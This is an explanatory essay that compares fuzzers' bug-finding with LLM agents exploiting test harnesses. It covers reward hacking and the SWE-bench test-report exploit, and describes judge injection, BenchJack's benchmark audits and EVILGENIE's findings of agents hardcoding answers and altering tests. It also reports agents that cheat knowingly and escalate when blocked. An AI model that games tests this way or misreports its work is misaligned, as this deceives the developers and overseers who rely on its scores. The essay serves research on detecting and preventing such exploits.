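# Harness exploits by LLM agents compared with the bug-finding of automated fuzzers

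## Fuzzers, language-model agents and test harnesses

A fuzzer is a program that tests another program by running it on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Security researchers use fuzzers mainly to find memory errors in C and C++ code. A language-model agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and act on the results. Developers mostly grade coding agents automatically, and occasionally an agent earns a high grade through a flaw in the grading system without having done the task. Fuzzers and agents can therefore both expose hidden flaws, but it is much less clear whether they find them by the same kind of search.

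A typical fuzzing result comes from Groß (2020) at Project Zero, a Google security team, who tested the code that Apple's devices use to open images. Messaging apps can pass an incoming picture to this code before the recipient does anything. The fuzzer started with around 700 image files and ran for several weeks on one Mac Mini. It altered files and passed each altered file to the parser, the part of a program that interprets a file's bytes. One bug it found was in the handling of DDS, an image format common in video games. When a DDS file gave invalid values for its size, the parser read past the end of a block of memory.

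The comparable case for agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a coding agent receives a real bug report from an open-source project and must write a patch. The scorer applies the patch inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, and runs the project's tests there. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a patch can include a short configuration file that changes every test's reported outcome to a pass. The task then counts as solved even though the bug remains, because the scorer accepts results from a container whose contents the agent can alter. Wang and colleagues built the exploit by hand, prompted by reports of a model that had copied SWE-bench answers from a project's stored history.

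In software testing, an oracle is the check that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Groß's oracle was a crash detector, which worked correctly, and the flaw was in the image parser. On SWE-bench, the flaw is in how the oracle itself, the scorer, is set up.

### Inputs, tests and scores

A program's input is the data it takes in, and a branch is a point where the program's next step depends on that data. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), a blog post about the fuzzer AFL, gives a simple example. An image program rejects a text file containing the word "hello". If the first byte is changed to the value that begins a JPEG file, the program still rejects the file, but it takes a different path at a branch before doing so. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps and mutates any input that reaches code not reached before. These stored inputs are called its seed corpus.

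A program crashes when it stops abruptly after an operation the system does not allow, such as reading memory outside its own. Many crashes are fairly harmless. Jurczyk (2020), also at Project Zero, fuzzed an image decoder on Samsung phones for about four weeks and counted 5,218 distinct crashes, though some bugs were probably counted more than once. More than 95% of the crashes were not critical.

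Coding agents are instead checked with unit tests, short pieces of code that each call one part of a program with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. A SWE-bench patch passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do.

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the scaffold. The model only turns text into text and keeps no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The scaffold supplies the instructions, carries out the commands the model outputs, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from first prompt to submission.

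Developers also use automatic scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from unit tests, a comparison with a known answer, or a second language model acting as judge. The method scales because nobody needs to read the attempts, but for the same reason a flaw in the scoring can go unnoticed for a long time.

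### Two meanings of "harness"

The word "harness" means different things in the two fields. A software library is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so it cannot run by itself. To fuzz one, someone must first write a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments and calls the library's functions in a sensible order. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, call this program a fuzz harness and list "fuzz driver" and "fuzz target" as synonyms. Jurczyk describes writing one under the heading "Writing the test harness".

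In work on agents, a harness is much larger. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an "evaluation harness" as the infrastructure that provides tasks and tools, records the steps and grades the outcome. It also uses "agent harness" to mean the scaffold. Hugging Face published its glossary after a staff member asked people at a 2026 conference what "harness" and "scaffold" meant and got different explanations.

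From here on, *fuzz driver* means the small program that feeds a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test, and *test harness* means the environment, tests and scorer used to run and grade an agent. The *verifier* is the part of a test harness or training set-up that accepts or rejects an answer.

Fuzz drivers have flaws too. *FuzzAgent* (2026) shows a driver, written by a language model, that allocates image memory for one pixel layout even when the input has selected a larger one. This error in the driver makes the video library crash. Sheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 94% of reported crashes were false alarms, and their own audit of 586 drivers in production use found 53 violations of their rules for a correct driver. A false crash satisfies the fuzzer's oracle even though the library is sound, much as a rewritten test report satisfies a scorer even though the bug is still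 there. Engineers filter out such crashes as a nuisance and don't accuse the fuzzer of cheating, because nothing in it represents the difference between a real bug and a false one.

### Exploits, misreadings and wrong answers

A harness exploit is an action that earns the score through a flaw in the test harness instead of by doing the task. Reward hacking is the broader practice of maximizing a score against the intent behind it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is badly chosen and cases where the environment leaves open a way around the challenge, but says the boundary between them is fuzzy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from programs that improve by mutation and selection. Simulated creatures scored on their average speed over the ground grew tall and toppled over. This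 was reward hacking but not a harness exploit, because the simulator worked and the fault lay in using average speed to measure walking. In another example, a program-repair system called GenProg was asked to fix a faulty sorting program. It made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. This was a harness exploit because the tests didn't check that the items were still there, though one could equally blame the choice of measure.

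An agent that honestly misreads a task is not exploiting the harness. Anthropic describes a fault in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked in one particular place. An agent that saved the script elsewhere failed through no fault of its own. Using a loophole is not always a harness exploit either. Claude Opus 4.5, working on a simulated flight booking, found a gap in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, and the scorer marked it as a failure.

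Ordinary wrong answers are harder to separate from exploits because a verifier sometimes accepts them. The share it accepts is its false-positive rate. An agent may therefore receive an undeserved pass after a genuine but failed attempt. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a borderline case. A newer model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, generally a defensible precaution, and in one evaluation this happened to sidestep a defect in the test harness. After an engineer repaired the defect, much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared.

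So evaluators need to examine what the agent did, as well as fix the flaw and see whether the score falls. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) classifies runs using command logs, file reads and writes, and changes to protected files, and it logs attempts even when they earn no credit. File changes can also mislead, since an edit to the test configuration may be a legitimate compatibility fix, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, warns.

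*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) measured how hard it is to tell exploit attempts from honest failures, using 60 runs by a small model. The runs were labelled by replaying each one and repairing its final state. Small language models monitoring the runs could not tell the two apart when the gap between score and real progress was the same. A more capable monitor would rank an exploit attempt as more suspicious than an honest failure about 80% of the time, though that figure is rough because the sample had only 14 exploit attempts. A deterministic check with two rules caught every known exploit, which is encouraging for exploits already described but is little evidence that the check would catch new ones.

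### Where the search can take place

Search here means producing candidates and keeping those that pass some check. It is undirected if the candidates are produced without any model of how they would succeed, and goal-directed if the searcher picks actions for their expected effect and changes them when that effect changes. A fuzzer searches only in its loop of mutation and execution, while a language-model agent might search in three places.

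Training is the largest of them. Even a small experiment by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, put 76,800 responses through the verifier in a single training run. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it and the verifier accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define exposure as the model's propensity to produce the exploit multiplied by the verifier's false-positive rate on it.

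An agent can also search within one run by reading files, trying something, seeing an error message and trying something else. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a file containing the answer hidden in their file system. The models kept their memory from game to game, and those that found the file often needed several games to do so. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the change in behaviour came from the accumulated text.

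Finally, the search can happen across parallel runs. Developers often start many independent runs of the same task and keep the best. If an exploit turns up in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of 100 runs contains it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Picking the highest-scoring run then selects the exploit, even if no single run did much searching. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a count from Anthropic of such exploits across independent runs of BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the answer key twice and tried and failed 16 times.

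These places are easy to confuse when only the transcript of one run is available. Suppose a model stumbled on an exploit in a few of many thousands of training attempts, and the rewards then made the exploit common. In a later run, the model may go straight to the right file and make the right change. This looks like planning because the false starts happened during training and don't appear in the transcript.

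Lehman and colleagues describe an exploit that arose without any foresight. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test environment by its inputs and not replicate there. Mutation and selection alone had produced behavior that would be deceptive in a person. A cunning result is therefore weak evidence of a cunning process, although the story does not settle anything about agents, since language models can plan in ways that these organisms could not. Models are also trained on text that contains many descriptions of known tricks, and an agent that repeats one is drawing on a search that somebody else carried out.

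### What hangs on the answer

An agent's harness exploit may come from broad undirected search, recall of known tricks, strategy aimed at the score, or a mixture of these. The source may differ from one exploit to the next.

If agents mostly repeat known tricks, repairing the known flaws should remove most of the trouble, but if they pursue the score by any open route, each repair mainly redirects them. Some results seem to favour each view. Wang and colleagues alternated automated attacks with repairs and reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. But Rogero reports that agents often escalate when one route is blocked. For example, after the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

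A fuzzer takes no instructions, but a user can tell an LLM agent not to exploit the harness. An agent that weighs what its user wants should then stop, whereas a habit reinforced by training might persist. Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban lowered the rate of exploits in all five models they tested but did not bring it to zero. In older tests by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, "Please do not cheat" left the rate unchanged at 80%.

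As fuzzing budgets grow, testers can use statistics to estimate what more tries will find. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) treats testing as sampling, like an ecologist's count of species in a forest. The discovery probability is the chance that the next try shows a new kind of behaviour, and it roughly equals the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tries so far. If a million inputs have produced 20 behaviours that occurred only once, the next input has about one chance in 50,000 of showing something new. Such estimates cover only what the oracle can recognize, so they would miss exploits that no detector flags. If agents find exploits by undirected sampling, developers could forecast in much the same way how many new ones another thousand runs would yield. The forecast would be far less useful if exploits depend on strategy, because a more capable model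 could then find in its first few runs what a weaker one had missed in all its runs.

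## How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) is one of the most widely used coverage-guided fuzzers, and researchers usually compare new ones against it. After its development stalled, volunteers gathered patches and research prototypes into a successor, AFL++ (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020). Both run the loop below, shown without its optimizations.

```
corpus = starting inputs
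seen   = {}                     # branches recorded so far

loop:
    seed = pick(corpus)
    n    = number of mutants this seed gets
    repeat n times:
        input  = mutate(seed)
        result = run(program, input)
        if result is a crash:
            report input
        else if result.branches has an entry not in seen:
            add input to corpus
            add result.branches to seen
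```

When AFL picks a seed, it prefers small, fast files that together cover every branch reached so far. It then mutates the seed in stages. First it makes small changes in a fixed order, such as flipping bits, adding small numbers, or writing in values that programmers often mishandle, like −1 or the largest integer. Then it applies several random changes at once, some of which insert or delete whole stretches of the file, and it may also join two seeds. None of these standard changes depends on what the file means or what the program does with it.

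To record branches, AFL gives every block of straight-line code a random number when it compiles the program and inserts a few instructions that run whenever execution enters the block. These instructions combine the previous block's number with the new one's and add one to the matching entry in a table. After the run, AFL sorts the counts into ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on up to 255. It keeps an input that puts any entry into a range no earlier input had reached for that entry. If an earlier input ran a loop four times, AFL discards one that runs it five times but keeps one that runs it nine times.

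The table is a rough summary of what happened. *SandPuppy* calls code coverage a proxy for the program's state, meaning everything it holds in memory, because fuzzers cannot measure that state directly. The table also loses information when two branches share an entry or when a one-byte counter passes 255 and returns to zero. AFL could therefore treat a branch taken exactly 256 times as one that never ran. Fioraldi and colleagues changed AFL++ so that a used counter never reads zero, which improved both coverage and speed. Freezing the counter at 255 instead made AFL perform worse. *Registered Report*, a study of AFL's internals, likewise found that minor changes to AFL's parameters can help or harm the results.

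### Four bytes at once, or one at a time

Suppose a program continues only if the first four bytes of its input equal a particular constant. Many file formats begin with such a "magic number". Four bytes can take 256⁴ values, about 4.3 billion, so a fuzzer that fills them in at random needs that many tries on average. At 1,000 tries a second, that takes nearly 50 days. Recording branches does not help, because the program compares all four bytes in one operation, so an input with three correct bytes takes the same branch as an input with none.

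LAF-Intel, a set of compiler changes that AFL++ includes, splits a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons. A correct first byte then reaches a new branch, so AFL keeps that input and varies it to find the second byte. Each byte takes 256 tries on average, so all four take 1,024, or about one second.

These figures assume that the fuzzer always changes the right place in the file. If it has to choose among a thousand positions, both figures rise a thousandfold, to about 4.3 trillion tries without the split and a million with it.

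The same reasoning gives a general rule. If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. Now suppose a bug requires k independent steps, each with probability p. Without any sign of progress along the way, all k steps have to come right in the same try. That happens with probability p^k, so the search takes about 1/p^k tries. If the fuzzer can save its progress after each step, it waits about 1/p tries for each one, and the total is k/p. For p = 1/256 the difference grows quickly:

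| Steps (k) | Tries without intermediate feedback (1/p^k) | Tries with it (k/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 512 |
| 4 | about 4.3 billion | 1,024 |
| 8 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,048 |

The figures in the second column assume favourable conditions: every step leaves a trace that the fuzzer records, later mutations do not undo earlier steps, and the fuzzer keeps working on the seed that has got furthest. If only one mutant in a hundred comes from that seed, each further step takes a hundred times as many mutants.

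Some fuzzers can skip most of the guessing. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019) built RedQueen to get past magic numbers and checksums, two common obstacles. RedQueen reads the two values in a comparison and looks for one of them in the input. If it finds that value, it replaces it with the other, which often satisfies the comparison within a few tries. To reduce false matches, it first replaces as much of the input as possible with random bytes while keeping the coverage the same. Fioraldi and colleagues compared six configurations of AFL++ on standard targets. On libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, only the configurations with RedQueen got far into the program. On the XML library libxml2, RedQueen made almost no difference.

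RedQueen is goal-directed in a very narrow sense, because it selects a change to the input for its expected effect on one comparison. It does not predict any effects beyond that comparison.

### Choosing where to spend the tries

Seed scheduling determines how many mutants each seed gets, which fuzzing researchers call the seed's energy. AFLFast, a modification of AFL by Marcel Böhme and colleagues, changes how AFL assigns energy. It models fuzzing as a Markov chain, in which each state is a path through the program and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. If a mutant of a seed on path i has probability p_ij of taking path j, the fuzzer needs about 1/p_ij mutants of that seed to reach path j.

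In practice these probabilities are very uneven. Random damage to an image file usually produces a file that the program rejects at once, so a few error-handling paths receive most of the mutants. AFL keeps mutating seeds that follow these paths, even after millions of tries have shown what is nearby. AFLFast instead gives each seed few mutants at first and more each time it picks the seed again, but reduces the number if many earlier inputs took the same path. In its best-known schedule, a seed's energy is proportional to 2^s / f, up to a limit, where s is how often the fuzzer has picked the seed and f is how many inputs have followed its path. If the fuzzer has picked two seeds equally often, but 100 inputs have followed the first seed's path and a million have followed the second's, the first gets 10,000 times as many mutants, unless it reaches the limit.

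This moves guesses to places where fewer have failed, which brings the actual number of guesses needed closer to k/p, though it does not improve any individual guess. AFL++ includes AFLFast's six schedules and adds two more, one favouring the newest seeds and the other favouring seeds that reach branches few others reach.

A developer who has just changed one function may want to test only that function. AFLGo is a fuzzer that directs its search toward a chosen location in the code. Before fuzzing starts, it calculates how far every block of code is from this target, counted in steps through the program's calls and branches. It then scores each seed by the average distance of the blocks the seed runs, and creates more mutants from the closer seeds. This preference is weak at first and grows over time, because mutating a seed with a close score may never produce an input that reaches the target.

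Researchers call this directed fuzzing, but the search is still undirected in the sense used here, because AFLGo measures how close an input came to the target only after running it. Like AFL, it mutates inputs without predicting which change would bring the program closer. A person chooses the target, and the fuzzer only ranks seeds by their measured distance from it.

### Errors that leave no trace

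An oracle that detects only crashes misses many memory errors, because a read slightly past the end of a block may return a harmless value. Sanitizers make these errors visible. AddressSanitizer, for example, surrounds blocks of memory with forbidden zones and adds a check to memory accesses, so that the program stops at the first out-of-bounds access. *Nyx-Net* (2021), which presents a fuzzer for network services, gives an example from dcmtk, medical imaging software. With AddressSanitizer on, the fuzzer found a crash within ten seconds. Without it, the fuzzer found the bug only in some runs, depending on the initial memory layout. An older fuzzer, AFLNet, found the crash without a sanitizer because it let the damage from the bug build up until the program failed.

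An assertion does the same for errors unrelated to memory limits. It is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. But somebody has to think of the condition first, and developers often remove assertions from the released version. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes an assertion in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that checks whether a count fits into 16 bits. The compiler drops this assertion from release builds, where the program silently cuts off the excess bits.

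Much wrong behaviour triggers none of these checks. A program may add up an invoice incorrectly, or let one user read another's messages, and then exit normally. If the faulty run reaches a new branch, the fuzzer saves the input in its corpus among thousands of harmless files, but does not report it. If the run uses only branches the fuzzer has already seen, the fuzzer discards the input. Park and Yun argue that fuzzers therefore tend to miss logic bugs in mature software, some of which agents have since found.

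The SWE-bench exploit belongs in this category because the scorer finishes without crashing and reports that the tests passed. A fuzzer aimed at the scorer could generate the exploit's configuration file and still report no bug. To catch it, someone would have to add an oracle, for example by submitting a patch known to be wrong and treating any pass as a scorer failure.

A long campaign without a crash is weak evidence that a program is sound. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Google's fuzzing service was already running about 10 trillion inputs a day, but even at that scale a fuzzer can't report a bug that no oracle detects.

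### Glitches in Super Mario Bros.

Branch coverage can fail to guide a fuzzer even when the branches are easy to reach. Consider a maze game in which each character of the input moves the player up, down, left or right. The program has only four branches of interest, one for each direction, and a fuzzer covers them almost immediately. After that, coverage is much the same whether an input leads into a dead end or toward the exit. Suppose the way out takes 20 moves, with one right choice out of four each time. Ignoring detours, a blind search would take 4²⁰, or about a trillion, tries. If the fuzzer could save each input that got one step further along the path, it would need about 80.

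IJON, a 2020 extension of AFL by some of RedQueen's developers, lets a person supply the missing feedback by adding a line or two to the program under test, so that selected values count as coverage. jiuhao47 (2024) quotes the IJON paper at length in the study notes *论文精读:IJON*. For the maze, the added line makes the fuzzer treat every new pair of x and y coordinates as a new branch. At most a few hundred pairs are reachable, so the corpus stays small. AFL++ has since adopted the method, and an example in Docs.rs' *afl 0.18.1* applies it to a maze of 31 by 31 squares.

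If every variable were exposed in this way, the fuzzer would save a huge number of trivially different inputs and slow down, so someone has to judge which values matter. A person can sometimes see structure that coverage misses. For example, objdump, a tool for inspecting compiled programs, converts a name into a number called a hash before looking it up. A name with one wrong letter usually has a completely different hash, so a near miss looks no better than a random guess. A person can recognize that the code is in effect comparing strings and add an annotation that rewards each correct character. The IJON paper reports more than 500 similar conditions in the software package that contains objdump.

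When there are too many values to save, IJON can instead maximize one of them. The team demonstrated this on Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs to the right through a level full of enemies and pits. The input was a sequence of button presses, and the annotation set Mario's x coordinate, his horizontal position, as the value to maximize. According to the text jiuhao47 quotes, the fuzzer found and exploited at least two of the game's well-known glitches and secret passages. *Nyx-Net* adds that IJON occasionally escaped from pits by wall jumping.

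According to TASVideos, a site about completing games with software tools, a wall jump is possible because the game still checks for a solid block beneath Mario while pushing him out of a wall he has partly entered. With the right timing, a block in the wall counts as floor and Mario can jump again. The game does not crash, which is typical of such glitches. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024) suggests that software researchers have paid little attention to them because they may not lead to crashes. IJON's fuzzer could find wall jumps only because the annotation rewarded their effect on Mario's position.

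The Nyx-Net team repeated the experiment with a fuzzer that saves the state of the running game partway through an input, so it can restart just before a difficult jump without replaying the earlier moves. With the most aggressive use of saved states, it solved levels about 11 times faster than IJON on average. On 52 processor cores, it solved the first level in under 26 seconds, the time a speedrunner (a player who tries to finish as fast as possible) needs to play it. Two of the fuzzer's three configurations also used a wall-jump glitch to solve level 2-1, which the IJON team had believed might be impossible.

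The fuzzer completed level 2-1 by trying a very large number of button sequences, most of which presumably ended in a pit, and keeping those that got Mario further. It does not distinguish a wall jump from an ordinary jump, since it treats both as button presses that raised a number. Someone who watched only the finished run might think the player knew the game's code intimately.

The instruction to raise that number came from a person, so the IJON team arguably supplied the goal. SandPuppy, a fuzzer built by Paliath and colleagues, doesn't need that instruction. It first fuzzes the program in the usual way and records the values of its integer variables. It then uses simple statistics to pick out variables worth following. For instance, if a variable rises consistently during a run, SandPuppy may classify it as a counter and reward inputs that push it higher. Like IJON, it solves levels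 of Super Mario Bros., but without a person specifying that the player should move right.

### Earlier exploits without foresight

Evolutionary algorithms produced similar surprises long before this, and some of them influenced automated testing. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Lehman and colleagues explain that the controllers applied so much force that its value overflowed and could come out as zero, which the simulator recorded as a perfectly gentle landing. This led Feldt to propose using evolution to find software bugs, and later researchers counted his work among the early examples of search-based software engineering.

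Blind search can find an exploit quickly when many random inputs trigger it, so a fast discovery doesn't show that the searcher understood the weakness. If a large share of random controllers apply too much force, p is large and only one step is needed, so the expected number of tries, 1/p, is small.

In the same year, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their internal boards to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the match. A human player who did this would be sabotaging the opponent, but the network's output happened to be encoded in a way that made enormous coordinates easy to produce, and selection favoured the networks that produced them.

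GenProg, the program-repair system that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list, provides two further cases. In one experiment, the scorer compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at the same time, although the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scorer counted missing answers as a perfect match, so every other candidate got full marks too. In another project, the scorer limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses none. Both were harness exploits by the definition used here. GenProg deleted the answer files through random edits to code, though many observers would suspect intent if an agent did the same today.

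*Back to Basics* (2018) later used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play Atari games. The method makes many copies of a network with small random changes, plays the game with each, and combines the best copies into the next starting point. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, it found a bug in the game. After the first level, the game failed to advance and the player kept collecting points. The researchers then ran the same network 30 times from different starting conditions, and it scored low in 22 of those runs. One would expect this pattern from fixed responses that work only from suitable starting conditions, although a player that knew about the bug might also fail to trigger it reliably.

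Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe them as a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes show that blind search can produce such exploits, but not how often it does, because researchers don't submit uneventful experiments.

Several of the anecdotes continue after the researchers repaired the flaw. When Charles Ofria changed his test so that digital organisms could no longer recognize it, they evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up their replication. Some passed the test by chance and then replicated faster. In another case, William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

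Finding a new route after a repair is therefore not enough to establish strategy, and neither is a surprising exploit. Selection among enough candidates can also produce a new route. The evidence for strategy is stronger when a single agent switches routes within a few actions, as Rogero reports of some coding agents, provided that random attempts would not soon have found the second route too. A description of the exploit alone omits how many attempts failed before it and how likely a random attempt was to succeed.

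## How agents exploit flaws in their test harnesses

How easily an agent can exploit a test harness depends first on the harness's flaws. Wang and colleagues, who built the SWE-bench exploit, reviewed earlier reports of reward hacking on benchmarks and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. They then built a tool that searches benchmarks for such flaws. Other researchers have studied what agents do when nobody asks them to look for flaws, and the results vary widely across models and kinds of task.

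### Eight classes of flaw

The SWE-bench exploit relies on the agent's patch and the tests running in the same container. Excess permissions let an agent tamper with more. In AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, the container for database tasks runs with administrator rights and can send commands to the software that manages containers on the host computer, though the tasks need neither permission. Wang and colleagues say that excess permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own but can turn a small flaw elsewhere into control of the whole machine.

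A scorer may also accept output that the agent could have forged. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 difficult programming tasks, writes each final score to a file and later reads it back without checking where the contents came from. The agent works in the same environment beforehand and can write to that file too. Sometimes the answers are published with the test, so an agent doesn't need to forge anything. NetArena, which tests the management of computer networks, published 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository, so an agent that can read the repository can look up each answer.

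Other flaws arise when the evaluator treats an answer as instructions. AgentBench's grader for database tasks passes some answers to a function that runs text as Python code, so an answer can contain code that alters the grader. WebArena, which tests how agents use websites, has a language model judge some answers. It pastes the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer begins and ends. In an exploit called judge injection, the answer includes a sentence telling the judge to accept it, and the judge may do so.

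The remaining two classes, weak string matching and gaps in scoring logic, concern the scoring rules. Some WebArena tasks only check that the expected words appear somewhere in the answer, so one long answer that lists every whole number from 0 to 999, along with "yes" and "no", passes many of them. In MLE-bench, which draws its tasks from machine-learning competitions, the scorer records no score if an error interrupts scoring, and the code that reads the result doesn't treat a missing score as a failure. GenProg benefited from a similar gap when its scorer counted missing answers as a perfect match.

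The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench as their example of a shared environment but list its main flaw as accepting untrusted output. Both descriptions fit, since the agent can rewrite the test results only because its files end up in the same container as the tests. The number of flaws in each class therefore depends partly on how one describes them.

### An agent told to find flaws

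Wang and colleagues' tool, BenchJack, guides a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) through an audit of a benchmark. The agent first reads the benchmark's code to find the tasks, the answers and the scoring functions, and works out where a tested agent's output reaches the scorer. It then scans for the eight classes of flaw and records each suspected flaw's location, its severity and the tasks it affects. Simple search programs help with the scan, for example by listing every place where the scorer runs text as code, but they tend to miss logic errors. Finally, the agent writes an exploit, runs it and revises it until it works on as many tasks as possible.

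The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, use only information and actions that a model would have in a real run, and solve none of the tasks. The last rule serves as BenchJack's oracle, because any points that such an exploit earns must come from a fault in the scoring. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers run a version of this check that takes much less work, by submitting empty answers to every task and investigating any that score above zero.

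BenchJack audited ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total and reported 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten, its exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the tasks are so varied that an exploit for the database tasks didn't work on the rest. A shared environment and accepting untrusted output were each a main flaw in four benchmarks. Judge injection and excess permissions were not the main flaw in any of them.

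Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The single-task flaws were numerous but made little difference to the total score. A single flaw in the shared parts of the harness, however, could let an agent exploit every task without finding another flaw.

After one round of repairs, the original exploits had almost stopped working on nearly all the benchmarks. But when BenchJack searched again, it often found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, a test of using desktop software. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to those two benchmarks' basic design, since patching the scoring code helps little while the agent and the scorer share an environment.

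The reduction to under 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks took up to three rounds of attack and repair. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero, meaning BenchJack could not find another exploit, but this doesn't prove that none exist. Claude Code carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so flaws it tends to miss could have survived every round.

These results measure what an agent can find when someone tells it to look for exploits. BenchJack's agent had the benchmark's source code, a list of common flaws and an instruction to score points without doing the tasks, while a coding agent in an ordinary run has a task description and a working folder. BenchJack shows that the verifiers of popular benchmarks accept exploits very readily, but it does not estimate propensity, the other factor in exposure. To estimate propensity, researchers have to observe agents that nobody has asked to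 cheat.

### Unprompted exploits of visible tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave early evidence of this, describing models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so METR concluded that they had understood what users wanted and cheated anyway.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) was designed to measure how often agents exploit flaws in their test harnesses. The researchers put each of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, in a folder with a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs the tests. The agent could read and edit everything in the folder, so it could copy the expected outputs into its program or change the tests, though nobody suggested that it do so. The researchers kept up to ten test cases per problem hidden, so that a program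 that only reproduced the visible answers would probably fail.

Such exploits were rare on 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded test answers on one problem, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered the tests on one. The other nine problems had faulty tests. One of them asked for any pair of numbers that met a certain condition. Countless pairs were valid for the simplest input, but the scorer accepted only (20250126, 1), so an agent could hardly pass without copying the expected answer. On these nine, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

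Gabor and colleagues say it is debatable what an agent should do with a faulty test. Hardcoding could be an attempt to give the user the output the tests require. It is still a harness exploit, because the program gets the score without solving the stated problem, but it is weaker evidence of bad intent than exploiting a sound test.

Gabor and colleagues also found many programs that fell between honest work and cheating. Claude Code's solutions to about a fifth of the sound problems worked only for some inputs. One tried every possibility when the input was tiny and otherwise printed 0, assuming that most large test cases had that answer. The researchers count this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting it would raise Claude Code's reward-hacking rate from 2.1% to 22.8%. Three of its partial solutions passed the hidden tests because the original problem's test cases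 were poorly chosen. A language model that read the programs detected such solutions better than the hidden tests did.

Rates are higher on some other kinds of programming task. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that about 30% of models' solutions were reward hacks on GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make existing software run faster. The correctness tests caught many of these, but in 18% of attempts the exploit passed. Some hacks stored the results of earlier calls, others were tailored to the test inputs, and a few gained speed by deleting features.

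Gabor and colleagues saw lower rates of cheating in Anthropic's newer reasoning models than in its older ones. They warn that this may be misleading, because a better model can solve more of a fixed set of problems honestly and might still cheat on harder ones. Later studies seem to support this warning. They also show agents finding existing solutions, an exploit that *EVILGENIE* gave its agents little chance to use because they had no web search and its puzzles had no project history.

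### Looking up the fix

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks take their tasks from real projects, where somebody has usually fixed the bug already and the fix is often public. An agent can therefore pass by finding the fix, without changing the tests or the scorer. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. NIST found agents looking up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair and finding answers to security exercises online.

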